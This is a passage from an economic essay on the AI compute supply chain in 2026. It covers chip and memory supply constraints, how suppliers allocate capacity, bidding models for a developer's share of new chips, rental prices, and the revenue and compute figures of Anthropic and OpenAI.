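Dwarkesh Patel argued in the later interview that a shortage this profitable should attract investment, using SemiAnalysis's own model of fab costs. About $6 billion of fab spending buys enough capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. He assumed that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year for the company running its models on it. Over five years, the first year's chips earn for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that goes to everyone else in the supply chain, the remaining revenue is more than 100 times the cost of the fab.

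The $100 billion figure is generous. Dylan Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, which cuts the ratio to about 60. He adds that this revenue also has to cover data centres, power and research. A ratio of 60 is still very high, and he agrees that it will eventually bring more supply.

Dylan Patel compares the delay before demand for chips reaches suppliers to a whip, in which a movement of the handle takes time to reach the tip. OpenAI and Anthropic know how many chips they want, but Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and its suppliers plan for fewer still because they have lived through earlier booms and busts. The German company Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, is near the end of this supply chain. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors made of many thin, nearly perfect layers, and perhaps fewer than a thousand people make them.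 Early in 2026 Zeiss did not think it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. It now plans to reach that level by the end of the decade, but demand has grown so much that Patel thinks even this is too few.

He thinks an extra $10 billion for Zeiss would speed up the expansion, but every other supplier would need similar funding, and he doesn't expect that before 2029. Investment across the AI industry will be around $2 trillion next year, while the leading developers will take in only hundreds of billions, so they can't yet pay for the expansion themselves.

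Prices also give suppliers only a weak incentive to expand where expansion matters most. Memory makers have raised prices quickly, but TSMC has raised them slowly, and ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. Buyers therefore pay far less for EUV machines than the machines are worth to them, which gives ASML less reason to increase production quickly.

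Failed predictions of scarcity give some reason to expect more compute than analysts forecast. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the price of a basket of metals would rise over the decade. He lost because producers and users found ways around the shortages. Dwarkesh Patel cites the bet as a reason to doubt his own forecast that compute prices will rise, but he suspects this case is different because compute is harder to expand or replace than metal.

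Producers already seem to be adapting. Micron, the third large memory maker, bought a fab in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips. The three memory makers should have about $300 billion of free cash flow in 2026, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), so they can afford to build. They also hope to stack DRAM cells vertically around the end of the decade, which would produce many more bits per EUV pass.

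Making AI chips in older fabs would be quicker, but the chips would be much worse. Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's chips had improved only about threefold on the same kind of operations between its 7-nanometre A100 and a much later 4-nanometre chip, partly through better design. He suggested that going back to 7 nanometres might therefore reduce performance by only about half. Dylan Patel disagreed because large models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. An older process fits less computing on each chip, so more data has to travel between chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use similar processes and differ two- or threefold in peak speed, but he puts the difference at about 20-fold when they run large models at 100 tokens a second. He thinks companies may still use older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough.

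High prices will probably bring in more supply than is currently planned, but not much of it before 2028. Fabs that open in 2027 are already under construction, and one ordered now won't open until 2028 or 2029.

### How suppliers choose among customers

Suppliers rarely auction scarce chips, and TSMC has sold its capacity to customers who committed early. Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did, perhaps with deposits in some cases. Some of Google's and Amazon's chips were also running late, so TSMC had less reason to hold capacity for them. Before accepting Nvidia's plans, TSMC checked whether makers of memory and circuit boards could keep up. By 2027 Nvidia should have more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Dwarkesh Patel cited.

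Dylan Patel believes Google lost out on chip capacity partly because it sold TPUs to Anthropic. Over about six weeks in mid-2025, Google asked for more TPU capacity several times, much of it for Anthropic. Demand for Google's own Gemini models then rose sharply. Google went back to TSMC, which said it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Patel says he pieced this account together from wafer orders and data-centre records. TPU shipments still doubled in one quarter of 2026, which fits his account because those chips probably came from orders Google had already placed.

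TSMC also favours products with steady demand. It would rather sell Amazon wafers for ordinary server processors than for Trainium AI chips, because it sees the processor business as more stable. A developer whose income has suddenly surged is therefore not an especially attractive customer, even if it offers a higher price.

Memory makers have begun to formalise the same approach. TrendForce reports that Samsung signs five-year agreements that it renegotiates every year, and that customers have prepaid for about a quarter of the contracted volume. SK hynix also takes deposits. Samsung's agreements for ordinary memory set a minimum price, which protects the company if the market collapses. These terms make building fabs less risky for memory makers, but leave less memory for buyers that arrive late.

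According to Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia supplies many small cloud companies so that no single customer has all the compute and can dictate terms. This limits how much compute one company can own more than how much it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several suppliers, so one developer can end up using chips that Nvidia sold to five different clouds.

### OpenAI's claim on the world's memory

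OpenAI tried to reserve part of the supply chain directly. On 1 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president and the heads of Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, in Seoul. OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix would expand their production of advanced memory for OpenAI's data-centre programme, Stargate, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DIGITIMES reported that both companies confirmed the figure. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI would receive whole wafers instead of finished memory chips (*OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*).

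The 900,000 wafers a month were far more than OpenAI could have used at the time. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, they would be enough for about 64 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, while OpenAI finished 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts in total. The amount makes more sense given Altman's ambition to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. Contrary Research puts the two companies' combined capacity in February 2026 at about 1.3 million wafers a month, so OpenAI's figure was nearly 70 per cent of the total.

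The timing was vague too. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI's Stargate project* (2025) quotes a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, saying that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. If he meant the total for that year, that many wafers would be enough for only about 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's announcement gives the figure as a monthly rate.

OpenAI signed letters of intent, which did not oblige it to buy memory or the memory makers to deliver it. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the market treated the letters as firm orders. Memory prices rose sharply afterwards, and in December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand. But the memory makers had built hardly any new fabs for years and demand from AI was rising, so prices would probably have gone up without the letters.

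Other buyers then made their own arrangements. In July 2026 the South Korean government announced $950 billion of planned deals with American companies, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026). SK hynix was to supply Nvidia and others with $750 billion of memory over five years, and Samsung was to supply Broadcom with $200 billion of memory and chip manufacturing. Fortune (2026) called the Samsung deal a contract, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Report a Surge in Chip Requests* it was a memorandum of understanding. NVIDIA (2026) describes its own agreements with SK Group as letters of intent. These deals may not be much firmer than OpenAI's, though Nvidia was already SK hynix's largest customer.

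By September, OpenAI was also working with Samsung on new chips, but Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*, reports that Samsung's chip-making business was running out of capacity. Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October, where he met about 50 Samsung executives at a seminar on AI and management, then had lunch with SK's chairman. Neither company announced a new memory agreement, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Jie describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target and "not a binding order".

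OpenAI may have smaller supply contracts that it hasn't published. Apart from any such contracts, most of its memory probably still arrives inside chips from Nvidia and other designers, which negotiate with the memory makers themselves.

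## Whether one developer could outbid everyone else

Suppliers mostly choose customers by their history together and how early they commit, so a developer can't get a year's supply of chips just by offering the most money. An open auction would suit a rich developer better, and the cost of a dominant share in one gives a sense of the sums involved.

### What a share of new chips costs

Suppose the year's new chips are a fixed quantity and everyone pays the same price. If one buyer spends $B$ and all the others together spend $R$, the chips sell for $B + R$ in total, and the buyer's share of them is

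$$s = \frac{B}{B+R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = R\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The buyer's share of the chips equals its share of the spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round number for $R$.

| Share of new chips | Buyer spends | Price, compared with a market without the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11 trillion | 1.1 times |
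| 30% | $0.43 trillion | 1.4 times |
| 50% | $1 trillion | 2 times |
| 70% | $2.3 trillion | 3.3 times |
| 80% | $4 trillion | 5 times |
| 90% | $9 trillion | 10 times |

Raising one developer's share from 10 to 30 per cent costs about $0.3 trillion, while raising it from 70 to 90 per cent costs $6.7 trillion. The cost climbs steeply because a buyer this large raises the price of its own chips. Suppose a market has 100 chips and the other buyers spend $1,000 in total. A buyer that also spends $1,000 gets 50 chips at $20 each. If it spends $1,500 instead, the price rises to $25 and it gets 60 chips. The extra $500 buys ten more chips at $50 each, twice the market price. Half of that money pays for the ten chips, and the other half covers the $5 price rise on the 50 chips the buyer would have had anyway. In general, one more chip costs a buyer with share $s$ about $1/(1-s)$ times the market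 price, which is twice the price at 50 per cent and five times at 80 per cent.

A developer can reduce this effect by bidding high for only a small part of its fleet. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid a premium for short-term compute while its multi-year contracts stayed at their old prices. This works only until a developer's long-term contracts end or it needs new ones, and sellers learn from each other's prices in the meantime.

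The formula also assumes that the others don't change their budgets. Some would probably drop out once the price passed what their chips earn, so a large share would cost less than the table shows. If they borrowed more to keep up, the share would cost more.

A developer that rents compute can spread the cost over time. A gigawatt of chips and buildings costs roughly $50 billion and has usually rented for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so a year's rent is about a quarter of the purchase price. If bidding raised the price of half of one year's new chips to $1 trillion, renting them would add about $250 billion a year to the developer's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's total compute spending ran at about $40 billion a year and its revenue at $68 billion a year.

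### What a developer can afford to pay

A developer can use investors' money to pay more for a megawatt than the megawatt earns, but not indefinitely, so what it earns from the capacity eventually limits its bid. In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. He put Anthropic's yearly revenue from each megawatt that serves customers as high as $50 million. OpenAI had lost money serving GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

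Dwarkesh Patel similarly guessed, in an essay on the developers' compute, that Anthropic's margin had risen from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 80 per cent on its Fable models. At an 80 per cent margin, compute could cost five times as much before Anthropic lost money on each answer.

These figures make the developers look somewhat better off than they are, because most of their compute doesn't serve customers. Dylan Patel puts the usual split at 40 per cent inference and 60 per cent research and training, so $50 million per serving megawatt is $20 million per megawatt of the whole fleet. Anthropic's accounts give about the same figure. If its power grew smoothly from 1.4 gigawatts to the forecast 5 or 6 during 2026, it had 3.1 to 3.5 gigawatts in mid-August. Its third-quarter revenue then comes to about $20 million a year per megawatt, and its compute bill to about $12 million. That leaves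 about $8 million per megawatt for higher bids, before salaries and other expenses.

Anthropic's most recent additions of compute brought in less revenue per dollar than its compute did on average. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 in the second. The compute bill rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue. Some of the new compute went to research, which earns nothing at first. But Anthropic attributes the fall in revenue per dollar of compute to the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term capacity, for which it had to bid highest. Its growth was also slowing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

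How far should a developer bid, if all it wants is profit? Let $p_0$ be the price per megawatt if the developer stayed out of the market, and $v$ its revenue per megawatt. With a share $s$, it pays $p_0/(1-s)$, and one more megawatt costs it $p_0/(1-s)^2$ once it counts the higher price on all the others. It gains by bidding higher until that cost reaches $v$, which gives

$$s = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{v}}.$$

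The table takes $p_0$ as $10 million.

| Revenue per megawatt | Most profitable share of new capacity | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 29% | $14 million |
| $50 million | 55% | $22 million |
| $100 million | 68% | $32 million |
| $250 million | 80% | $50 million |

A developer that earned $50 million on every megawatt, and faced only rivals who earned far less, could profitably take more than half of the new capacity. The first row is closer to the case of a developer that puts 60 per cent of its compute into research and counts no income from it. The real ceiling is between these two cases and depends on how much investors will pay for better models later.

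Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt each year to win about 70 per cent of the new capacity in 2028. He forecasts that the world will add 70 gigawatts that year, so together they would rent 49 gigawatts for $1.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion a year. The same capacity would cost $500 billion to $700 billion a year at current prices.

He was describing two developers, and they would be bidding against each other as well as everyone else. If both earn $v$ per megawatt and each ends up with a share $s$, the condition becomes

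$$v\,(1-s)(1-2s) = p_0.$$

With $50 million of revenue per megawatt, each developer gets about 35 per cent, at a price of $33 million. Together they have 69 per cent, very close to his 70, and the price is inside his range. But neither has the 55 per cent it would have had without an equal rival.

### The argument for a $250,000 chip

These calculations take revenue per megawatt as given, but Dwarkesh Patel argues in his essay that it could rise much higher. Suppose a model running on one H100e could do everything a software engineer does. An engineer costs more than $250,000 a year at current market rates, so the chip should also rent for more than $250,000 a year. He put this rent at 15 times the spot price in the summer of 2026 (the price for immediate rental without a long contract).

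That rent is about $28.50 an hour, which implies a spot price of about $1.90. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s, so it would bring in about $170 million a year, more than three times Anthropic's best figure. Dwarkesh Patel used a more cautious version in the interview, in which a gigawatt supports about a million white-collar workers at $100,000 each. That comes to $100 million per megawatt, which he called surprisingly low.

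If compute became this expensive, he expects three effects that would all favour the leading developers. A newcomer with no revenue couldn't afford the chips to catch up. Chips would move from uses that earn little, such as generating short videos, to work that earns more. And the developer of the best model could charge a much larger premium for it.

He bases the last effect on the Alchian–Allen effect from economics. Adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper, so buyers shift towards it. Suppose a weak AI model needs three chip-hours for a task that a strong one finishes in one. At $2 an hour, the strong model saves the customer $4 on compute, so its developer can charge up to $4 extra. At $20 an hour, the developer can charge up to $40 extra. A developer with the most efficient model could therefore raise its bids partly because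 compute had become expensive.

### Whether wages would set the rent

Most objections to this argument come from Dwarkesh Patel's readers, in the comments under the essay. One reader points out that the essay treats value as price. A chip that does an engineer's work produces something worth $250,000, but who gets that money depends on competition. If several developers offer equally good AI engineers, they will undercut one another, and customers will pay much less than an engineer's salary.

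I think this objection is right about developers' profits and only half right about rents.

When chips are scarce, developers compete for them even if they also undercut one another on the price of answers. The rent depends on what the highest bidder left without chips would have paid. If many developers have an engineer-level model, that bidder has one too, and the rent rises towards what customers pay for the work. Chip owners then collect most of the gain, and no developer can outbid the rest. If only one developer has such a model, it only has to outbid the next-best use of the chip, so it pays a modest rent and keeps a wide margin. One developer could therefore dominate the bidding precisely when compute rents stay well below $250,000.

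Dwarkesh Patel considers the objection that ten million extra software engineers might push down what an engineer earns. He replies that economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Skilled immigrants, for example, generally don't lower wages in the long run, because they specialise and invent things that make other people's work more valuable. But he concedes that AI labour may arrive too fast and in too large a quantity for this pattern to hold.

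The commenters think it will. Workers take years to move into new specialities, while a developer can copy an AI worker at once and switch it to another job the same day. Immigrants also create work for others by spending their wages, which AI systems don't do. One commenter suggests that the $250,000 might apply to the first conversions from human to AI work and then fall to $50,000, which would still be three times the mid-2026 price.

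The sums support the commenters. About 39 million H100e should be running at the end of 2026, and renting them all at $250,000 each per year would cost nearly $10 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, so customers would have to spend nearly a tenth of that output on AI work just to cover the rent. Software engineering alone could hardly account for that much spending. The rent could stay that high only if AI systems did many other well-paid jobs too, and some of those jobs depend on things that compute can't speed up, such as testing a new drug in people.

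Another comment compares AI with bitcoin mining, where the network pays a fixed reward however many machines compete for it. New machines divide the same income until miners barely cover their costs. AI has no fixed reward, so more chips can earn more in total, and the commenter thinks this strengthens the part of the essay about supply. In bitcoin, too, when entry was difficult, the profits went to whoever controlled the scarce part, sometimes the chip designer or the factory.

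### Rivals, users and unreleased models

A developer can make money from a rented chip without a frontier model. Dylan Patel says that anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, run the Chinese open-weight model Kimi on it, offer it on a marketplace for AI models and earn more than the $10 million to $15 million per megawatt that the compute costs. He thinks this is already pushing rents up. These small operators are part of $R$ in the bidding formula, and each improvement in open models raises what they can pay.

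The Alchian–Allen effect gives one answer to this, since open models need chips too and expensive chips put wasteful models at the greatest disadvantage. But it's not clear that open models are the wasteful ones. One commenter argues that they often deliver more for the money, so ten copies of the Chinese model GLM-5.5 might be a better use of the hardware than one copy of GPT-6. Another replies that a thousand copies of GLM-5.5 will fail at some tasks that ten copies of Fable 5 can solve. Both can be right about different tasks, in which case the leading developers would outbid everyone for chips to do the hardest tasks but have much less of an advantage on routine ones.

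Efficiency gains also weaken the prediction that current uses of AI will lose their chips. Small models have improved, and the compute needed to produce an answer of a given quality has been dropping quickly. Several commenters expect it to drop faster than rents rise. If they are right, a chatbot answer as good as one from 2026 could get cheaper even as chip rents rise.

Users also keep a good part of the gain, and a developer can't bid for chips with that money. Dylan Patel's examples are the trading firm Jane Street, a large customer of both developers, and Meta, which is rumoured to have once supplied as much as a tenth of Anthropic's business. He believes both make far more from the models than Anthropic does, Jane Street by trading and Meta by improving its advertising. He cites no financial accounts for either company, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast.

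A developer could respond by selling less of its compute and using more for its own work, such as AI research. Dylan Patel expects this, and argues that a developer will stop supplying a trading firm once it can get more value from the same chips itself. That would raise what compute is worth to the developer without bringing in any cash. Dwarkesh Patel describes the cost from an investor's point of view: if each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, a developer with 20 gigawatts that moved a tenth of them from customers to training would give up $200 billion a year.

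Withholding a model has a similar effect. At the time of the interview in August 2026, OpenAI had not released its Astra model, and Dylan Patel believed Anthropic was holding back the successor to Mythos. He argues that while a developer keeps its best model inside the company, rivals catch up with the models it does sell, and its revenue per megawatt stalls or falls. It then can't pay much more for compute than others can. OpenAI was selling a version of Astra by November, but longer delays would matter more. Dylan Patel expects blended revenue of $70 million to $80 million per megawatt at the end of 2027 if the developers can keep releasing their best work. Dwarkesh Patel thinks only a slowdown in progress or releases would keep the figure as low as $100 million.

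### Rental prices in 2026

Rents rose in 2026, but by much less than a factor of 15. Epoch AI reported an increase of about 30 per cent by May. According to Dwarkesh Patel, spot prices rose by more than 40 per cent between a low in February and the summer. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

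By mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the transaction price, $250,000 a year is about ten times the market rent instead of 15, although the two spot figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Old chips have also kept their value. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers are renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 are more than 60 per cent above their launch level. In a market with enough chips, rents for a generation as old as Hopper would normally be falling.

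Rental prices were more mixed in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that over the week the implied rent for the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour, while that for the B300, also a Blackwell chip, fell to $10.85. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk wrote the same day that rentals of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some large clusters with fast connections between the chips were getting more expensive.

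That fits Dwarkesh Patel's point that the developers can't use just any spare chip, because they have to protect their models and customers' data and need many connected chips in one place. So a developer competing for a large cluster has fewer sellers and fewer rivals, and the price of a single H100 is a poor guide to what it pays.

Long contracts slow the rise in prices. A developer usually signs before the data centre is built, and it can negotiate then because no scarce chips are on offer yet. Dylan Patel therefore expects most compute to be priced at under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. High bids apply mainly to the small part of the supply that is already built and not yet rented.

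### SpaceX as a seller

SpaceX had AI computing capacity to lease in 2026. Google is leasing Nvidia GPUs from it until June 2029 for $920 million a month, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That comes to about $11.50 per chip-hour, which Dwarkesh Patel estimates is around twice the summer spot price. If all the chips draw as much power as a GB200, Google pays about $48 million per megawatt a year. Dylan Patel puts the figure at $40 million and says SpaceX can recover its whole investment in a year at such prices.

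Google wanted the chips quickly. According to 董's *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*, a Chinese report citing Reuters, SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the agreed number. If it was still short after a month's grace, Google could cancel, or accept fewer chips and pay proportionally less. By late November, the implied rent for a B300 was within 6 per cent of the price Google had agreed in June, so the rest of the market may have been catching up, although an implied rent isn't a transaction price.

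Anthropic's payments to SpaceX have also risen steeply since the summer. Cape Fear Advisors point to SpaceX's accounts, where one unnamed customer's share of revenue rose from 19.5 per cent in the second quarter to 34.5 per cent in the third. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. When the US securities regulator asked about the deal, SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the deal ended.

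SpaceX rented out chips that its own developers could have used. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk told staff the company was trailing its rivals. He said that how much money each chip earned mattered most, and that a company that couldn't cover the cost of its chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's income, and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

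This is the clearest case so far of compute moving from a developer that earns little from it to developers that earn more. But if Anthropic pays about what Google does, the two leases cover only about 1.2 million H100e, or 3 per cent of the compute that should be running worldwide at the end of 2026. SpaceX is also still expanding its own fleet, and either side can end the leases at short notice.

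### Owners that keep their chips

Dylan Patel doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell enough compute for the two leading developers to reach 70 or 80 per cent of new capacity. Owners that refuse to sell make a large share more expensive and limit how large it can be.

Suppose owners keep a fraction $w$ of the new chips for themselves, and would have accounted for the same fraction of the others' spending. The remaining bidders then have $(1-w)R$ to spend on whatever the buyer doesn't take, and a share $s$ of all new chips costs

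$$B = R\,\frac{s\,(1-w)}{1-w-s}.$$

Google probably gets around 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026, and Meta perhaps 10. If both kept their whole share, no one else could have more than 60 per cent, and buying half of all new chips would cost $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion. But about half of Google's chips go to its cloud business, which rents to outsiders. If Google withheld only the other half and Meta still kept everything, the limit would be 75 per cent, and buying half of all new chips would cost $1.5 trillion.

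Neither Google nor Meta refuses on principle to supply outside developers. Google already supplies Anthropic with TPUs. Dylan Patel thinks Meta is building data centres without a tenant so that it can later choose between running its own models in them and renting them to an outside developer, depending on which would earn more. He thinks Meta could charge $25 million to $50 million or more per megawatt.

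A high enough bid might therefore get chips from either company, but Google is unlikely to accept a low price. It pays SpaceX $40 million or more per megawatt for extra capacity, and Musk says Google wants more, as Kowalski reports. While Google pays that much, it has little reason to part with its own chips for less, and few developers earn enough per megawatt to offer more.

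## Reinvesting income from automated labour in hardware

A developer's bid for chips depends on what its models earn, which depends partly on how many chips it already has. AI systems that write software or answer customers' questions do work that companies would otherwise pay people to do. Developers sell this automated labour, spend the income on more chips, and run more AI workers on them. They also use part of their compute for research, which produces better models that earn more per chip. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop.

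If the loop of reinvesting income from automated labour in hardware ran faster at one developer than anywhere else, that developer's share of the world's compute would rise every year for as long as suppliers had chips to sell. The loop's speed depends on a few ratios, most of which now appear in company accounts.

### A minimal model

Suppose a developer rents $C$ megawatts of capacity. A fraction $f$ serves customers and earns $v$ per megawatt each year. Every megawatt costs $p$ a year, including those used for research. If the developer spends all its income on next year's capacity, it can afford

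$$C' = \frac{f v}{p}\, C.$$

If $f$ is one half, $v$ is $50 million and $p$ is $12.5 million, a megawatt brings in an average of $25 million across the whole fleet. That is twice what it costs, so capacity doubles every year on income alone. If $p$ rises to $25 million, the income only covers the capacity the developer already has, and growth stops.

The growth factor $fv/p$ equals the developer's revenue divided by its compute bill, so anyone can calculate it from the company's accounts without knowing $f$, $v$ or $p$ separately.

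Renting makes the loop faster while compute is cheap. A megawatt of chips and buildings costs roughly $50 million to buy, so a developer that bought its capacity could use the same income to add only half a megawatt for each one it had. Leaving aside power and upkeep, it would grow 1.5-fold in a year, while the renter would grow twofold. If prices double, the owner still grows 1.25-fold because it has already paid for its old chips, while a renter paying the new price on all its capacity stops growing. A renter on multi-year contracts pays the new price only on what it adds, so it grows 1.5-fold, at $12.5 million for each old megawatt and $25 million for each new one.

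The model leaves out salaries and other running costs, which make a large difference. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times its compute bill, but after its other costs, excluding a one-off donation charge, the money left for compute was only about 1.15 times the bill. If pay in shares is also excluded, since it uses no cash, the ratio is about 1.26, based on the adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent that Nolan reports. Tax matters less for now, since a developer that spends all its income on rent has no profit to tax.

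Borrowing works in the other direction, because it lets a developer buy chips before it has earned the income to pay for them. Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The fraction $f$ can also fall, because a developer that wants better models next year has to move chips from serving customers to research this year.

The one-year lag is the crudest assumption. A renter pays month by month, so if it finds customers for new capacity at once, their payments can cover the rent. Anthropic's second-quarter income, after other costs, would have covered only about two-thirds of its third-quarter compute bill, while its third-quarter income covered all of it. With no lag, a developer whose growth factor is above 1 can expand as fast as it can find customers and get chips, but it risks getting chips without having customers for them.

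### From growth to a larger share

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a developer that doubles its own stock every year loses a third of its share each year. The table shows this for a developer that starts with 10 per cent of the world's stock and funds its growth from income alone, with the one-year lag.

| Fraction serving customers | Revenue per serving megawatt | Cost per megawatt | Capacity after a year | Share of world stock after a year |
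|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $50 million | $12.5 million | 2 times | 6.7% |
| 1/2 | $50 million | $25 million | unchanged | 3.3% |
| 1/3 | $50 million | $12.5 million | 1.3 times | 4.4% |
| 1/2 | $100 million | $25 million | 2 times | 6.7% |
| 1/2 | $100 million | $12.5 million | 4 times | 13.3% |

Only the last developer increases its share of the world's AI compute. Its revenue per megawatt has to double while its rent stays the same, which is most likely if its models improve much more than its rivals' do.

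If the world's stock of AI compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the rate to which growth in chip production may slow later in the decade, a developer that doubled its capacity each year would increase its share from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent after one year and 13.8 per cent after two.

A developer can raise its share much faster by buying heavily. Suppose the world stock of AI compute triples each year, and a developer that starts with 10 per cent buys half of all additions. Its share rises to 37 per cent after one year, 46 per cent after two and 49 per cent after three. As long as it buys half of the additions, its share approaches 50 per cent but never passes it.

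The first year is by far the hardest. To go from 10 to 37 per cent of a total that has tripled, the developer must multiply its capacity by 11, compared with 3.7 in the second year and 3.2 in the third. With about 39 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2026, it would have to add another 39 million in the first year. If the chips were as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, they would need about 32 gigawatts and cost $400 billion a year to rent at $12.5 million a megawatt. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter ran at $68 billion a year. Demand on this scale would also push the rental price well above $12.5 million a megawatt.

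The rent $p$ also depends on how much other buyers spend. If all developers' incomes grow faster than the supply of chips, rents rise, and a developer gains a larger share of compute only if its income grows faster than other buyers' spending.

You and Bye cite an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue, reportedly running at $65 billion by the end of July, was about a third of that, while its share of running compute at the end of 2026 will probably be 10 to 13 per cent. On a rough calculation, its share of compute would move towards a third if every company bought chips only with revenue from generative AI and spent the same proportion of it. But Google and Meta pay for many of their chips with advertising income, so the actual tendency is much weaker.

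### Revenue and losses through the third quarter of 2026

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's compute bill | 3.4 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

Anthropic's figures are taken from its prospectus or calculated from it by subtraction. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 18 per cent second-quarter growth reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

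Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the nine months, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The second quarter was its only profitable quarter of the past seven. Its net loss of $104 billion so far this year is mostly an accounting effect of its rising valuation, which made its convertible debt worth more.

Anthropic has been close to funding itself. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, while its quarterly compute bill rose by well over half. Customers were therefore paying for the chips Anthropic used, although other companies had financed the data centres. Investors' cash still helped, because suppliers are more willing to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a tenant that has $131 billion in the bank.

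By contrast, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, which was more than its revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If OpenAI's compute spending is on course for the $50 billion that its president expected for 2026, its third-quarter compute bill was around $14 billion, and its revenue covered about 70% of that. OpenAI's fleet would shrink if the company relied on income alone, and investors pay for the growth.

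OpenAI's costs still exceed its revenue, but the ratio of costs to revenue is falling. Its adjusted costs grew by about 25% between the two quarters, while its revenue grew by almost 50%. Cape Fear Advisors gives audited 2025 figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and about $34 billion in costs, or $2.60 of costs per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, costs including share pay were about $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

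The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic books the whole price, while OpenAI often books only its share. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. It also makes Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute look relatively larger if the cloud companies' own chips serve some of those customers.

### Research compute and customer compute

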